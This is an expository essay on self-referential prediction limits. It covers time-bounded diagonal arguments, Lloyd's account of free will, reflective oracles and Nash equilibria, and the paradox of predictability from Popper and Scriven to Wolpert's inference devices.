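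The levels continue without end. Sifnaios proves that the function d, which turns the index of an adjudicator into the index of its contrary program, does not depend on the oracle, so the contrary program has the same text at every level, although its behaviour changes with the oracle. We could also combine the answers from all the finite levels into a single oracle, but that oracle is also a set X, so it has a jump too.

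No known machine can serve as a halting oracle. Real programs, however, have limited time, and a judge that has more time than the program can determine what the program does within that limit.

### The same argument with a clock

Suppose success means printing 1 within 1,000 steps. A total and correct adjudicator is easy to write, since it can run each program for 1,000 steps and check the output. The diagonal argument now limits how fast an adjudicator can be.

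The contrary program again runs the adjudicator on its own text and prints 1 if the verdict is "fail". Suppose everything else it does takes 50 steps.

| Steps until the verdict | Verdict | What the contrary program does | Is the verdict correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | "fail" | prints 1 at step 950 | no |
| 900 | "pass" | stops at step 950 without printing 1 | no |
| 1,200 | "fail" | has printed nothing by step 1,000 | yes |

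In the last row, the program prints 1 at step 1,250, which is too late to count. A correct adjudicator must therefore take more than 950 steps on this program.

The general result comes from Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, which classifies infinite sequences of zeros and ones by how quickly a Turing machine can print them. A time limit T gives a number of steps T(n) for each n, such as n². A sequence meets the limit if some machine prints its first n digits within T(n) steps, for every n. The following construction produces a sequence that does not meet it:

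1. List all machines that print zeros and ones.
2. Add a clock to each machine. If the machine misses the deadline for a digit, it prints only zeros from then on.
3. The machines now print exactly the sequences that meet the limit. A machine that missed a deadline prints a sequence that ends in zeros, which is easy to print on time.
4. Build a new machine whose n-th digit is the opposite of the n-th digit of the n-th sequence.

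The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list, so no machine can print it within the limit. The clocks make it possible for an algorithm to list the machines, whereas no algorithm can list exactly the algorithms that always return a verdict. The new sequence is therefore computable, but computing it takes longer than T.

Hartmanis and Stearns also show that any time limit that grows faster than T² is enough to print new sequences. T is squared because imitating other machines takes extra time. Their Turing machines may have any number of tapes, but the machine that imitates them all has a fixed number. If it stores several tapes on one, its head may have to travel over all the used tape squares to imitate a single step. The number of used squares grows with the number of steps, so imitating T steps can take about T² steps. A better simulation, published in 1966, reduced the slowdown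 to a logarithmic factor.

Hartmanis and Stearns prove that multiplying a time limit by a constant never changes which sequences a machine can compute within it. They rebuild the machine to store two symbols in each tape square, so that it performs two of its old steps in one new step.

### Lloyd's argument about decisions

In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), Seth Lloyd uses these theorems to explain why people feel that they have free will. He defines a "decider" as anything that takes in a question, processes it and answers yes or no. If a computer could in principle simulate the laws of physics, it could also simulate any physical decider, including a person. The halting problem then implies that no general method can determine whether a decider will ever reach a decision.

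Real decisions have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers deciders with a time limit T. He counts a missing answer as "no", just as a dog that has not decided to flee in time has to fight. He arranges the answers in a table with a row for each decider and a column for each question, then swaps "yes" and "no" along the diagonal. If a general method could compute every entry within the limit, some decider in the table would give these swapped answers. Where its row crosses the diagonal, its answer would then have to differ from itself, which is impossible. So any general method for predicting deciders must sometimes take longer than the decider itself.

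Lloyd's sketch leaves out the few steps needed to reverse an answer. If the time limit grows faster than the length of the input, the speed-up result allows us to first double the speed of the supposed method, which leaves enough time for the reversal.

A second version of the argument concerns deciders that can simulate any decider, including themselves. Lloyd concludes that simulating one's own decision takes longer than making it. People therefore do not know what they will decide until they have gone through the process, even in a deterministic world. Quantum randomness would not remove this limit. It would not make decisions freer either, since people resort to a coin toss when they cannot decide.

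The "Turing test" of the title consists of four questions that a decider asks about itself. Is it a decider? Could a computer simulate its reasoning? Can it simulate itself and others, at least partially? Can it predict its own decisions? According to Lloyd, anything that answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe it has free will. A thermostat does not qualify because it cannot simulate anything, but Lloyd thinks a computer's operating system could qualify.

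### What the theorem implies for a single decider

The theorem rules out a fast method that is right about every decider, but individual deciders can still be easy to predict. For example, the feedback circuit with x′ = not y and y′ = x returns to its starting state every four steps. To find its state after a trillion steps, we only need the remainder when a trillion is divided by 4. The remainder is 0, so a circuit that starts at (0,0) is back at (0,0).

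Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, describe a machine that is slow but trivial to predict. Given an input of n bits, it computes the 2ⁿ-th prime number and then halts without any output. With 30 bits it has to find roughly the billionth prime, but anyone who has read its code knows in advance that it will halt and output nothing. A general method can include a list of such machines and answer at once whenever it recognises one. Similarly, astronomers can predict the orbit of a gas planet quite well from Kepler's laws, without following its molecules.

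Lloyd accepts that some deciders are predictable, but also writes that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must "on average" put in at least as much effort as we do. The diagonal argument doesn't support this claim about averages. It shows only that every general method is too slow or wrong in some cases, which may be rare or unlike any decision that people make.

Time in the theorem is also measured in steps, so a faster machine can still predict a decision before the decider reaches it. Suppose a decider takes a million steps at a thousand steps per second, or about 17 minutes. An outside machine that needs ten steps to simulate each of these, but performs a million steps per second, finishes in ten seconds. The decider cannot defeat this prediction by running the outside machine's program itself, because that would take ten million steps, ten times as many as its decision takes.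 Lloyd describes such a case, in which a computer simulates a brain faster than the brain works, and remarks that it would be demoralising to be told one's own hard-won decision in advance.

In self-prediction, the decider and the predictor share the same hardware, so the predictor cannot use a faster machine. A complete step-by-step simulation of oneself therefore has no obvious way to finish before the decision itself. But one can predict a decision without simulating it. Lloyd describes going to the same restaurant in Santa Fe for years, studying the menu at length, feeling that anything was possible, and always ordering the same half plate of chile rellenos. Lloyd's wife always knew what the order would be, presumably from past lunches, and Lloyd could have used the same evidence.

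Lloyd's theorem about deciders without a deadline is also weaker than it sounds. It states that a decider that can simulate any other cannot answer all questions about its own future decisions. By Lloyd's definition, such a decider answers a question about itself by running its own decision process, so its answer is right whenever it reaches a decision. But if it will never reach a decision, it cannot always report that.

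### Whether speed matters for freedom

Krumm and Müller accept that Lloyd's result explains why deterministic agents often appear to be free. They dispute that it shows anything about whether agents actually are free, and argue that the speed of a prediction is irrelevant to that question.

Krumm and Müller imagine a cook called John, who can make thousands of different breakfasts. One evening, a machine scans John and his apartment in perfect detail, and a computer in a locked safe begins to simulate them. The next morning, John remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The simulation correctly predicts this. Someone might tell John that his memories made no difference, because the state of the apartment the night before had already settled what he would cook. According to Krumm and Müller, this challenge is equally good or bad whether the computer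 finished half an hour before breakfast or long after it.

This seems right about freedom, but it doesn't affect Lloyd's point about self-prediction. The prediction stays in the safe until John has decided, so he can't use it or act against it. But an agent that wants to know its own decision in advance needs the prediction before it decides.

Krumm and Müller would instead ask whether the computer could have predicted the omelette without representing John's memories of his wife. If every successful simulation must contain a counterpart of those memories, however slowly it runs, it makes sense to call the memories the source of the decision. They name this property "computational sourcehood". They conjecture that many processes have it, because a machine that can imitate all others will typically have to do so step by step.

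The conjecture has proved hard to state precisely. The slow prime machine shows that it cannot hold for every process. It also requires a way to tell whether one machine's run contains another's. A test that requires a simple function to read the imitated machine's states from the imitating machine's would miss a simulation that encrypts everything except the part it is currently working on. If the function may be complex, a machine that only keeps its input and counts its steps would pass as a simulation of everything, because the function could do the simulating itself.

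Krumm and Müller therefore propose that the function should preserve structure, so that similar states of the imitated machine correspond to similar states of the imitating one. They have no rigorous definition of "similar". *Free Agency and Determinism* (Krumm and Müller, 2023) restricts the conjecture to a large class of machines, still to be specified, and leaves it unproved.

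## Verdicts that may be random: reflective oracles

A program cannot defeat a judge that it cannot query, or one whose verdict arrives after the program's time has run out. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (*Reflective Oracles*, 2015) describe a reflective oracle, a judge that programs can query about themselves. It answers questions about probabilities and may answer at random in borderline cases. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, a single reflective oracle replaces the endless series of ever stronger oracles, because it also answers questions about the programs that consult it.

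### Questions about probabilities

The programs here can toss coins as well as consult the oracle, so the same program may output 1 on one run and 0 on the next. For now, we consider only programs that are certain to halt and output either 0 or 1.

A query (M, p) consists of a program M and a fraction p between 0 and 1. It asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle O returns 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". It is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

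- If M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, then O(M, p) is certain to be 1.
- If M outputs 1 with a probability less than p, then O(M, p) is certain to be 0.

If the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and O may return 1 with any probability from 0 to 1. M may consult O, so the conditions also apply to programs whose behaviour depends on O.

For example, a program that tosses two coins and outputs 1 if both land heads does so with probability 1/4. The oracle must return 1 if the threshold p is 0.2 and 0 if p is 0.3, but it may return either if p is 1/4. A program that tosses no coins and never consults the oracle outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1. At the threshold 1/2, the oracle's verdict on such a program is therefore definite and correct.

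Programs can also use the oracle to measure a probability by binary search. They start with the threshold 1/2, move to 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and keep halving the remaining interval. Ten calls narrow it to a width of 1/1024. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which uses reflective oracles in a theory of learning among several agents, describes this search. If a threshold equals the probability, a random answer decides which half the search continues in, but the search still converges to the right value.

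Each call to O uses fresh randomness, even if a program repeats a query, so its probability of returning 1 on each possible query describes the oracle completely.

### The contrary and self-confirming programs

The contrary program is now M = 1 − O(M, 1/2). It obtains its own text through the recursion theorem, queries O on whether M is more likely than not to output 1, and outputs the opposite of the answer. If O returns 1 on this query with probability x, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

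| Value of x | Probability that M outputs 1 | What O must return | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| less than 1/2 | more than 1/2 | always 1, so x = 1 | no |
| more than 1/2 | less than 1/2 | always 0, so x = 0 | no |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | anything | yes |

The oracle must therefore answer with a fair coin toss. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that this holds for every reflective oracle.

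The oracle's answer does not predict any particular run. Someone who makes the same query from outside gets a separate coin toss, which matches the program's output only half the time. In Sifnaios's three-way trade-off, the oracle gives up definite verdicts but gets the probability right.

The value 1/2 also depends on the threshold. With M = 1 − O(M, 1/4), the same reasoning shows that M must output 1 with probability 1/4, so O must return 1 with probability 3/4. The value also depends on the calls being independent. Suppose a program makes the query (M, 1/2) about itself twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0. If O returns 1 with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability (1 − x)². This must equal 1/2, so x is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. If the second call always repeated the first answer, x would be 1/2.

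The self-confirming program, M = O(M, 1/2), outputs 1 with the same probability x that O returns 1. If x is 0, M never outputs 1, so 0 is the correct answer for O to return. If x is 1, M always outputs 1, so 1 is correct. The value 1/2 is also consistent, because O may then return 0 or 1 with any probability. No other value is consistent. If x were 0.7, for instance, M would output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, so O would have to return 1 every time, which would make x equal to 1. Different reflective oracles can therefore return 1 for this program with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, whereas all of them return 1 for the contrary program with the same probability.

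### Why a reflective oracle exists

A more elaborate program might call the oracle a thousand times about itself, estimate x from the answers and then choose its output to make the oracle wrong. This does not work. Let P(x) be the probability that the program outputs 1. A small change in x changes the probability of each possible series of a thousand answers only slightly, so P(x) changes gradually too. There are three possibilities:

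- If P(0) is at most 1/2, the oracle can always return 0.
- If P(1) is at least 1/2, the oracle can always return 1.
- Otherwise, P(x) is above 1/2 at x = 0 and below it at x = 1, so it equals 1/2 somewhere in between. The oracle can use that value of x.

This settles the case of one program that makes a limited number of calls about itself. A reflective oracle must satisfy the conditions for infinitely many programs at once, and these programs may query each other in any pattern. For this general case, Fallenstein and colleagues use Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem applies to rules that assign a set of points to each point of a space, and it gives conditions under which some point belongs to the set assigned to it.

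For the contrary program, the space is the interval from 0 to 1. The rule assigns to each x the set of answers that would be right if O returned 1 with probability x. This set contains only 1 when x is below 1/2 and only 0 when x is above 1/2. When x is 1/2, it is the whole interval, so 1/2 belongs to its own set. If we allowed only one answer at 1/2, say 0, no point would belong to its own set. This freedom to return anything at equality makes the theorem applicable.

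In the full proof, each point of the space consists of two infinite lists. The first gives, for every query, a probability that the oracle returns 1. The second gives, for every program, a supposed probability that it outputs 1. A program that is partway through its run counts as a separate program. The rule assigns to each pair of lists all the new pairs that satisfy these requirements:

1. The new oracle list follows the old program list. For the query (M, p), it contains 1 if the old probability for M is above p, 0 if it is below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if the two are equal.
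2. The new program list follows from each program's next step. If the program tosses a coin, its new probability is the average of the old probabilities for the two ways in which it may continue. If it calls the oracle, the average is weighted by the old oracle list. If it halts, its new probability is its output, 0 or 1.

Suppose a pair of lists belongs to its own set. The second list then agrees with what each program does in its first step, therefore also in its first two steps, and so on for any number of steps. The probability listed for any program that is certain to halt must then be correct, so the first list is a reflective oracle.

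Kakutani's theorem requires the space to be convex, so that it contains every mixture of two of its points, and compact, which rules out missing edges. The assigned sets must be convex and non-empty. Also, if a series of points approaches a limit, and points chosen from their sets approach one too, the second limit must belong to the set assigned to the first. Lists of numbers between 0 and 1 meet all these requirements, but each list is infinitely long, so the proof uses a version of the theorem for infinitely many dimensions, which Ky Fan published in 1952.

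### Programs that may run forever

The first versions of these oracles gave useful answers only about programs that are certain to halt. Fallenstein (2015), in *Multibit reflective oracles*, removed this restriction by letting the oracle assign outputs to runs that never halt. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle may divide the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs, so the total probability it gives to 1 can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. It then returns 1 at thresholds below that total and 0 at thresholds above it.

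Another small program shows why this freedom is necessary. Suppose M calls O(M, 1/2) repeatedly until the answer is 0, and then outputs 1. If the oracle returned 0 with any positive probability, M would be certain to get a 0 eventually and output 1, so the oracle would have to return 1 every time, which is a contradiction. A consistent oracle must therefore always return 1 for M, even though M then runs forever and never outputs anything.

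Every reflective oracle gives this answer, which is a false "pass" if we read it as a verdict. A reflective oracle therefore does not always judge general-purpose code correctly, even when its answers are definite. Its answers about a program's output probability are fully reliable only if the program is certain to halt.

### Approximating the oracle

No algorithm can compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to any desired precision. If one could, a program M could use it to estimate, to within 1/3, the probability x that the oracle returns 1 on (M, 1/2). M would then output 0 if the estimate was above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. M tosses no coins, so its output is fixed and the oracle must return that output with certainty, which makes x either 0 or 1. The estimate is accurate enough to tell these apart, so M outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, which is a contradiction.

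Leike and colleagues nevertheless proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that an algorithm can produce a series of estimates for each answer probability that converges to the right value, although it never indicates how close the current estimate is. Halting is also limit-computable, because an algorithm can start with the estimate "runs forever" and change it if the program halts. The estimate changes at most once, but until it changes, nobody can be sure it is final.

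Their algorithm lists all queries and works in stages:

1. At stage k, it considers tables that contain an answer probability for each of the first k queries. The probabilities must be multiples of 1/2ᵏ.
2. It runs the programs in these queries for k steps, using the table as the oracle and leaving a small margin for rounding. A program that takes longer, or makes a query that is not in the table, counts as having no output yet.
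3. It accepts a table if the outputs so far do not contradict it.
4. It then looks for an acceptable table at the next stage that changes none of the earlier values by more than 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. If there is none, it goes back and tries a different table.

The search never runs out of tables, because Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a reflective oracle exists, and rounding its values gives an acceptable table at every stage. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the algorithm returns to it only finitely often. After the last return to stage k, the values there can change by at most 1/2ᵏ in total. But a contradiction may not appear until some program produces an output after a million steps, and no one can tell whether one is still to come.

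The method is far from practical, because at stage 10 there are 1,025 possible values for each of ten queries, or about 10³⁰ tables. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) extend the algorithm to programs with more than two possible outputs in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They also point out that not all reflective oracles are limit-computable. An oracle can return anything about simple programs that run forever, so those answers can encode any information, much as the numbers chosen by Sifnaios's adjudicators can encode a set.

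Some reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a program with a halting oracle can compute it to any precision, and it is no more powerful than a halting oracle. According to Leike and colleagues, no single program can decide halting with every reflective oracle. If one could, a program with the limit-computable oracle could calculate the probability of each answer the oracle might give about that program and do the opposite, as in the argument above. They explain that the random answers remove the information a program would need to decide halting.

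Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, considers predictors that do almost as well as any hypothesis in a given class. With deterministic oracles, jumping to a stronger oracle makes the best predictor for one class computable, but the stronger oracle also defines a larger class, whose best predictor it cannot compute. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor for a class can belong to that class.

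### Comparing the answers with repeated verdicts

For the contrary program, the oracle's value must be 1/2, which is the mean of the repeated verdicts. Sifnaios asks whether every reflective oracle returns this mean whenever the verdicts eventually repeat.

A reflective oracle need not return the mean verdict. To compare the two, we replace each ASK(B) in a program with the call O(B, 1/2). They can differ on the self-confirming program, because its verdict stays at 0 if it starts there, but a reflective oracle may always return 1. The pair of programs with period 3 shows that no reflective oracle returns the mean everywhere.

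In this pair, A outputs 1 if its calls about A and B return the same answer, and B outputs whatever its call about A returns. Let a and b be the probabilities that the oracle returns 1 about A and B. Then A outputs 1 with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), and B outputs 1 with probability a. We can check every possible value of a:

- If a = 0, B never outputs 1, so b = 0. The two answers are then always the same and A always outputs 1, so a would have to be 1. This is a contradiction.
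- If a = 1, B always outputs 1, so b = 1. Then A always outputs 1 as well, which is consistent.
- If a is strictly between 0 and 1, A must output 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The difference between A's probability and 1/2 is (2a − 1)(2b − 1)/2, so either a or b must be 1/2. But if a is not 1/2, the oracle's answer about B is definite and b is 0 or 1. Therefore a = 1/2, and b can be anything.

The only possible values of a are 1/2 and 1. The repeated verdicts on A, starting from (0,0), average 1/3, which no reflective oracle can return. Sifnaios uses the opposite coding, so the average is 2/3 and the possible values are 0 and 1/2.

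The pair might seem an unfair test, since its verdicts would never change if they started at (1,1). Wen's paradox avoids this objection. Its programs are "ASK(B) and not ASK(C)", "not ASK(A), or ASK(C)" and "ASK(A) and ASK(B)", and all eight starting tables lead to the same cycle. With an oracle, they output 1 with probabilities b(1 − c), 1 − a(1 − c) and ab. Going through the cases as before gives exactly three solutions:

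| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second solution | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Third solution | about 0.71 | about 0.71 | about 0.29 |
| Mean of the repeated verdicts | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The exact values in the third solution are 1/√2, 1/√2 and 1 − 1/√2. They are close to the means but cannot equal them, because they are irrational and the mean over a finite cycle is always a ratio of whole numbers.

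One reason for the mismatch is that the repeated verdicts are correlated, while the oracle's answers are independent. In Wen's cycle, A and B both have the verdict 1 in one round out of three. Two independent answers that are each 1 with probability 2/3 would both be 1 with probability 4/9. The contrary program reads only one verdict, so this difference cannot arise, and the match in that case does not generalise.

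A reflective oracle need not agree with a verdict, even one that settles from every start. In the example where A is "ASK(B) or ASK(C)", B is "ASK(A)" and C is "not ASK(A)", the verdict on A always settles at 1. But a reflective oracle may return 1 with probability 1/2 for A, probability 0 for B and probability 1/2 for C. Each program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle breaks no condition.

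### Choosing with one call

Fallenstein and colleagues designed these oracles for agents that have to predict a world containing other agents. Suppose an agent can choose action 0 or action 1, and the value of each outcome lies between 0 and 1. The agent uses an auxiliary program E, which simulates the world once with each action. If the outcomes have the values u(0) and u(1), E outputs 1 with probability

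(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2.

This is above 1/2 if action 1 is better and below 1/2 if action 0 is better. If the outcomes are random, the same holds for their average values. The agent can therefore decide with a single call, O(E, 1/2), and take the action it returns.

In one example, action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15. If we count $20 as 1 and $15 as 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, which is below 1/2, so the oracle must return 0 and the agent gets $20. If the two actions are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may return either answer. This procedure follows causal decision theory, which rates each action by what it would cause.

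Without the oracle, an agent could simulate the world many times and compare the averages. But if the world contains another agent that does the same, each agent's simulation has to include the other's, and neither finishes. With the oracle, E simulates the other agent by making that agent's one call, so the simulation ends.

### Matching Pennies

In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code and can predict each other perfectly. If the first player chooses heads, the second predicts this and chooses tails, but the first can predict that too and would choose tails. No pair of choices is stable, because the losing player would always switch. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride*, where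 Vizzini tries to guess which of two cups Westley has poisoned by considering what Westley would expect him to think.

A halting oracle does not help, because it covers only programs that do not consult it, and here both players do. Suppose instead that they consult a reflective oracle. Let h be the probability that the first player chooses heads and t the probability that the second player does, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. The first player wins with probability t by choosing heads and 1 − t by choosing tails. The first player's auxiliary program therefore outputs 1, which stands for heads, with probability (t − (1 − t) + 1)/2 = t. The same calculation gives 1 − h for the second player.

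If t is above 1/2, the first player always chooses heads, so the second always chooses tails, and t is 0. If t is below 1/2, the first player always chooses tails, so the second always chooses heads, and t is 1. Both cases are contradictory, so t must be 1/2. For the second player to choose at random, 1 − h must be 1/2 as well. Both players therefore choose heads half of the time, and neither can gain by changing strategy. The two conditions are the same as in the two-sentence liar cycle, where one sentence repeats the other's verdict and the other sentence reverses it.

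Each call must use fresh randomness, because if repeated calls returned the same answer, the second player could repeat the first player's call, learn that player's choice and win every time.

The probabilities need not be equal. If matching on tails earns the first player only half as much as matching on heads, the second player has to choose heads with probability 1/3. Otherwise one side would be better for the first player, who would always choose it, and the second player would exploit this.

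A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose through a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. Classical game theory starts from a list of players and lets them randomise, whereas here an opponent is just another part of the environment and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

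Conversely, any method for finding Nash equilibria can find the oracle's answers to a finite set of queries, provided that their programs call the oracle only about queries in the set, and only a limited number of times. Fallenstein and colleagues turn the search for consistent answers into a game with one main player for each query (M, p). This player earns p for choosing 0. For choosing 1, the player earns, on average, the probability that M outputs 1 when the players' choices serve as the oracle's answers. The player therefore prefers 1 exactly when the oracle should return 1. Other players copy these choices independently, to allow for repeated calls. With n queries and at most B calls per program, the game has n(2B + 1) players, so the program that outputs 1 only after two zeros requires five. Since the answers for such a finite set can be computed this way, the uncomputability arises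 only when one oracle has to cover all programs.

### Why the players must share an oracle

Suppose both players win if their choices are the same. Each should choose heads if the other is more likely to choose heads than tails. There are three equilibria: both always choose heads, both always choose tails, or both toss a fair coin. These correspond to the three answers an oracle may give about the self-confirming program. The conditions on the oracle do not favour any of the three, so the players' equilibrium depends on which oracle they have.

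If one player's oracle selects heads and the other's selects tails, the players always lose. Each oracle is reflective, but it is right only about programs that consult it, and the other player consults a different oracle. The proof that players reach a Nash equilibrium therefore assumes that they share a single oracle.

Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical but find it hard to justify for human players. It is more plausible for a single agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment. They also speculate that members of the same culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share an oracle.

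## Predictions that their subject can read

Nobody can build a reflective oracle exactly, but people read predictions about themselves all the time. A poll can change how people vote, and a forecast that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it. The paradox of predictability concerns an extreme case where a predictor must show its prediction to a subject that always does the opposite.

In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, the philosopher Ismael (2019) describes a box that has a red light and a green light and is fed predictions about which one it will flash. If the prediction is "green", it flashes red, and if the prediction is "red", it flashes green. The box is simple to build and entirely deterministic, yet nobody can feed it a correct prediction.

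*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) uses P for the prediction and A for the action, each either 0 or 1. A correct prediction requires P = A, but the box sets A = not-P, so the predictor has to solve P = not-P, which has no solution. The box is a physical version of the contrary program, with a signal in place of the self-query gate.

Knowing more about the box does not help the predictor. Suppose the predictor prints 0 whenever it finds no solution. Anyone can then work out that the box will do 1, and so can the predictor. But printing 1 instead would also be wrong, because the box would then do 0.

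### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

In 1950 Karl Popper argued that a machine cannot fully predict its own future, even if classical physics governs it. According to Rummens and Cuypers, two of his three arguments concern limited information. In one, the machine would have to describe its own act of describing, and in the other, it cannot store enough information about itself. The remaining argument uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In it, the machine must predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a machine that answers every mathematical question with an error message. Anyone could predict that message, so Popper has not identified a physical event that the machine cannot predict.

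From 1960 on, Donald MacKay developed an argument about belief. An observer who knew the complete state of someone's brain might correctly predict that person's choice. But if the person learned of the prediction and believed it, their brain would be in a different state, and the prediction might no longer hold. MacKay concluded that the choice remains "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it.

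This conclusion requires that a true prediction stay true whether or not its subject reads and believes it. Rummens and Cuypers find the requirement implausible because it ignores how reading a prediction can affect its subject. Suppose the box flashes green if it receives no prediction, and we write "green" on a card and seal it in an envelope. The card is right, even though it would have been wrong if we had fed it to the box.

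In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) tried to make the argument without having the prediction announced. The subject has all the predictor's data, can repeat the predictor's calculation, and cares more about surprising the predictor than about which option to take. For example, if two options are worth 10 and 7 and a surprise is worth another 5, a subject expected to take the better option gains by switching, since 7 + 5 is more than 10.

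Suppose a person wants to defy prediction, and the data imply a true prediction of which option they will choose. A rational predictor would infer it, but the person would make the same inference and choose something else, making the prediction false. Scriven concluded that the data must imply either a false prediction or none. Psychologists already knew that publishing a forecast can spoil it, but they could always keep the forecast secret. Scriven wrote that "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." He meant his argument to rule out even a secret forecast, because the person can infer it without being told.

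Scriven argues that even if we knew everything about a person, that person would not have to do what we predicted. In Scriven's experiment, someone guesses aloud whether Scriven will turn left or right, and Scriven does the opposite each time. If the guesses are random, the chance that none of ten matches what an omniscient predictor would have said is 1 in 1,024, so Scriven has almost certainly defied at least one prediction that such a predictor would have made. As Scriven admits, this ability is fairly trivial, and programmers can easily give it to a computer.

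### Who finishes the calculation

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson found that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the subject can both finish their calculations. The predictor needs enough computing power to work out what the subject will do, including the subject's own calculations, and the subject needs enough to repeat the predictor's calculation.

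A predictor and its subject may not both be able to finish their computations. Suppose each needs at least one step more than the other can perform. A powerful enough predictor is possible for any given subject, and vice versa, but no pair of step limits meets both requirements. If the predictor can perform 1,000 steps and the subject 900, the predictor finishes but the subject never obtains the prediction. If the numbers are reversed, the predictor does not finish and can only guess. The subject does not falsify a finished prediction in either case.

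Lewis and Richardson see no reason to accept the premise, and they think that its leading to Scriven's conclusion is a reason to reject it. They grant that every predictor fails against some possible subject, but Scriven wanted the stronger conclusion that a single subject could defeat every possible predictor. Letting the subject wait until the predictor has finished does not establish this either, because if the predictor may also wait for the subject, both may calculate forever, in which case the subject never chooses.

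The box with two lights reads the prediction instead of calculating it, so it does not need this premise. It only needs time to react. Rummens and Cuypers therefore require the predictor to print its prediction at a fixed time before the action. This deadline stops a fast predictor from waiting until the box can no longer respond and then "predicting" an action that is already under way. Under this rule, a single box defeats every predictor, however powerful, as long as the prediction reaches it.

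### What the paradox supports

The paradox implies only that nobody can tell the box what it will do. The box's action may still be determined, and someone may still be able to predict it.

Suppose the predictor feeds "green" to the box. An observer who knows this writes "red" in a notebook and keeps it closed. The box flashes red, so the observer was right. Its wiring and the prediction it received determined this outcome. The only impossible task was feeding the box a correct prediction in time for it to react. The computer that Krumm and Müller lock in a safe is in the same position as this observer.

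Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. In a deterministic universe, the initial state and the laws fix both P and A. An observer outside the universe makes a prediction P* that only has to satisfy P* = A, which is always possible because P* has no effect on anything. If the predictor is part of the universe, its prediction is the physical event P, which the laws have already fixed. P = A is then an additional condition, which may not hold.

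In their view, Scriven overlooked this distinction. The initial state and the laws imply what the subject will do, but the predictor may be unable to print it without making it false, because the subject does the opposite of whatever the predictor prints. The subject can't do the opposite of what the laws imply, since they imply what it actually does.

Many predictors inside the universe succeed, because their predictions barely affect what they predict. An astronomer's calculations exert some gravitational pull on Jupiter, but far too little to matter. Scriven notes that even a subject with n options who tries to defy predictions can falsify at most n − 1 different ones at once. If one person predicts "red" and another "green", the box cannot prove both wrong.

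Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intelligence that knew the positions of all particles and the forces acting on them could calculate the whole future. Ismael argues that determinism does not imply that such an intelligence could exist inside the universe. In Newton's physics, an object missing from a list of known objects might interfere with the others, so the list settles the future only if it is complete, and no observer can establish that it is. In special relativity, what happens here a year from now may depend on a signal that is now almost a light year away, and no information about it can have reached us yet.

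This explains why determinism does not guarantee a perfect predictor of everything, but even a predictor with complete information about the box would have trouble predicting it. Ismael attributes this to interference, since the prediction is one of the causes of what it predicts. To know what the box will do, the predictor must first know what its own prediction will be.

Ismael therefore disputes Lloyd's view that people feel free because simulating a decision takes longer than making it. If people could simulate their decisions quickly, they could still look at the result and do something else. But this ability is not free will, because the box has it too. Freedom also does not require being unpredictable. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of someone who is predicted to help a neighbour repair a shed, sees no good reason not to, and helps. It seems implausible that the correct prediction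 made this choice less free.

### Wolpert's inference devices

The physicist David Wolpert proved a related theorem, in which the predictor has to answer questions about itself. He defines an inference device as any part of the world that can be set up with a yes-or-no question and then displays one of two answers. The device can infer a quantity if, for every yes-or-no question about that quantity, some setup of the device guarantees the right answer.

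No device can infer the answer it will display. The question "Will your answer be no?" shows this, because "yes" and "no" would both be wrong. Ismael uses the same question to connect the paradox of predictability with self-reference.

The theorem assumes that the device is part of the world it is asked about, that it must display one of the two answers, and that it can be asked about its own display. It assumes nothing about the laws of physics or the device's computing power. A device that may leave a question unanswered avoids the contradiction. The theorem does not limit how well a device can answer questions about planets, or about anything else that its display does not affect.

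In *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026) propose a laboratory experiment based on the theorem. For any deterministic predictor with a known limit on its running time, they use the recursion theorem to build a contrary program that controls the experiment.

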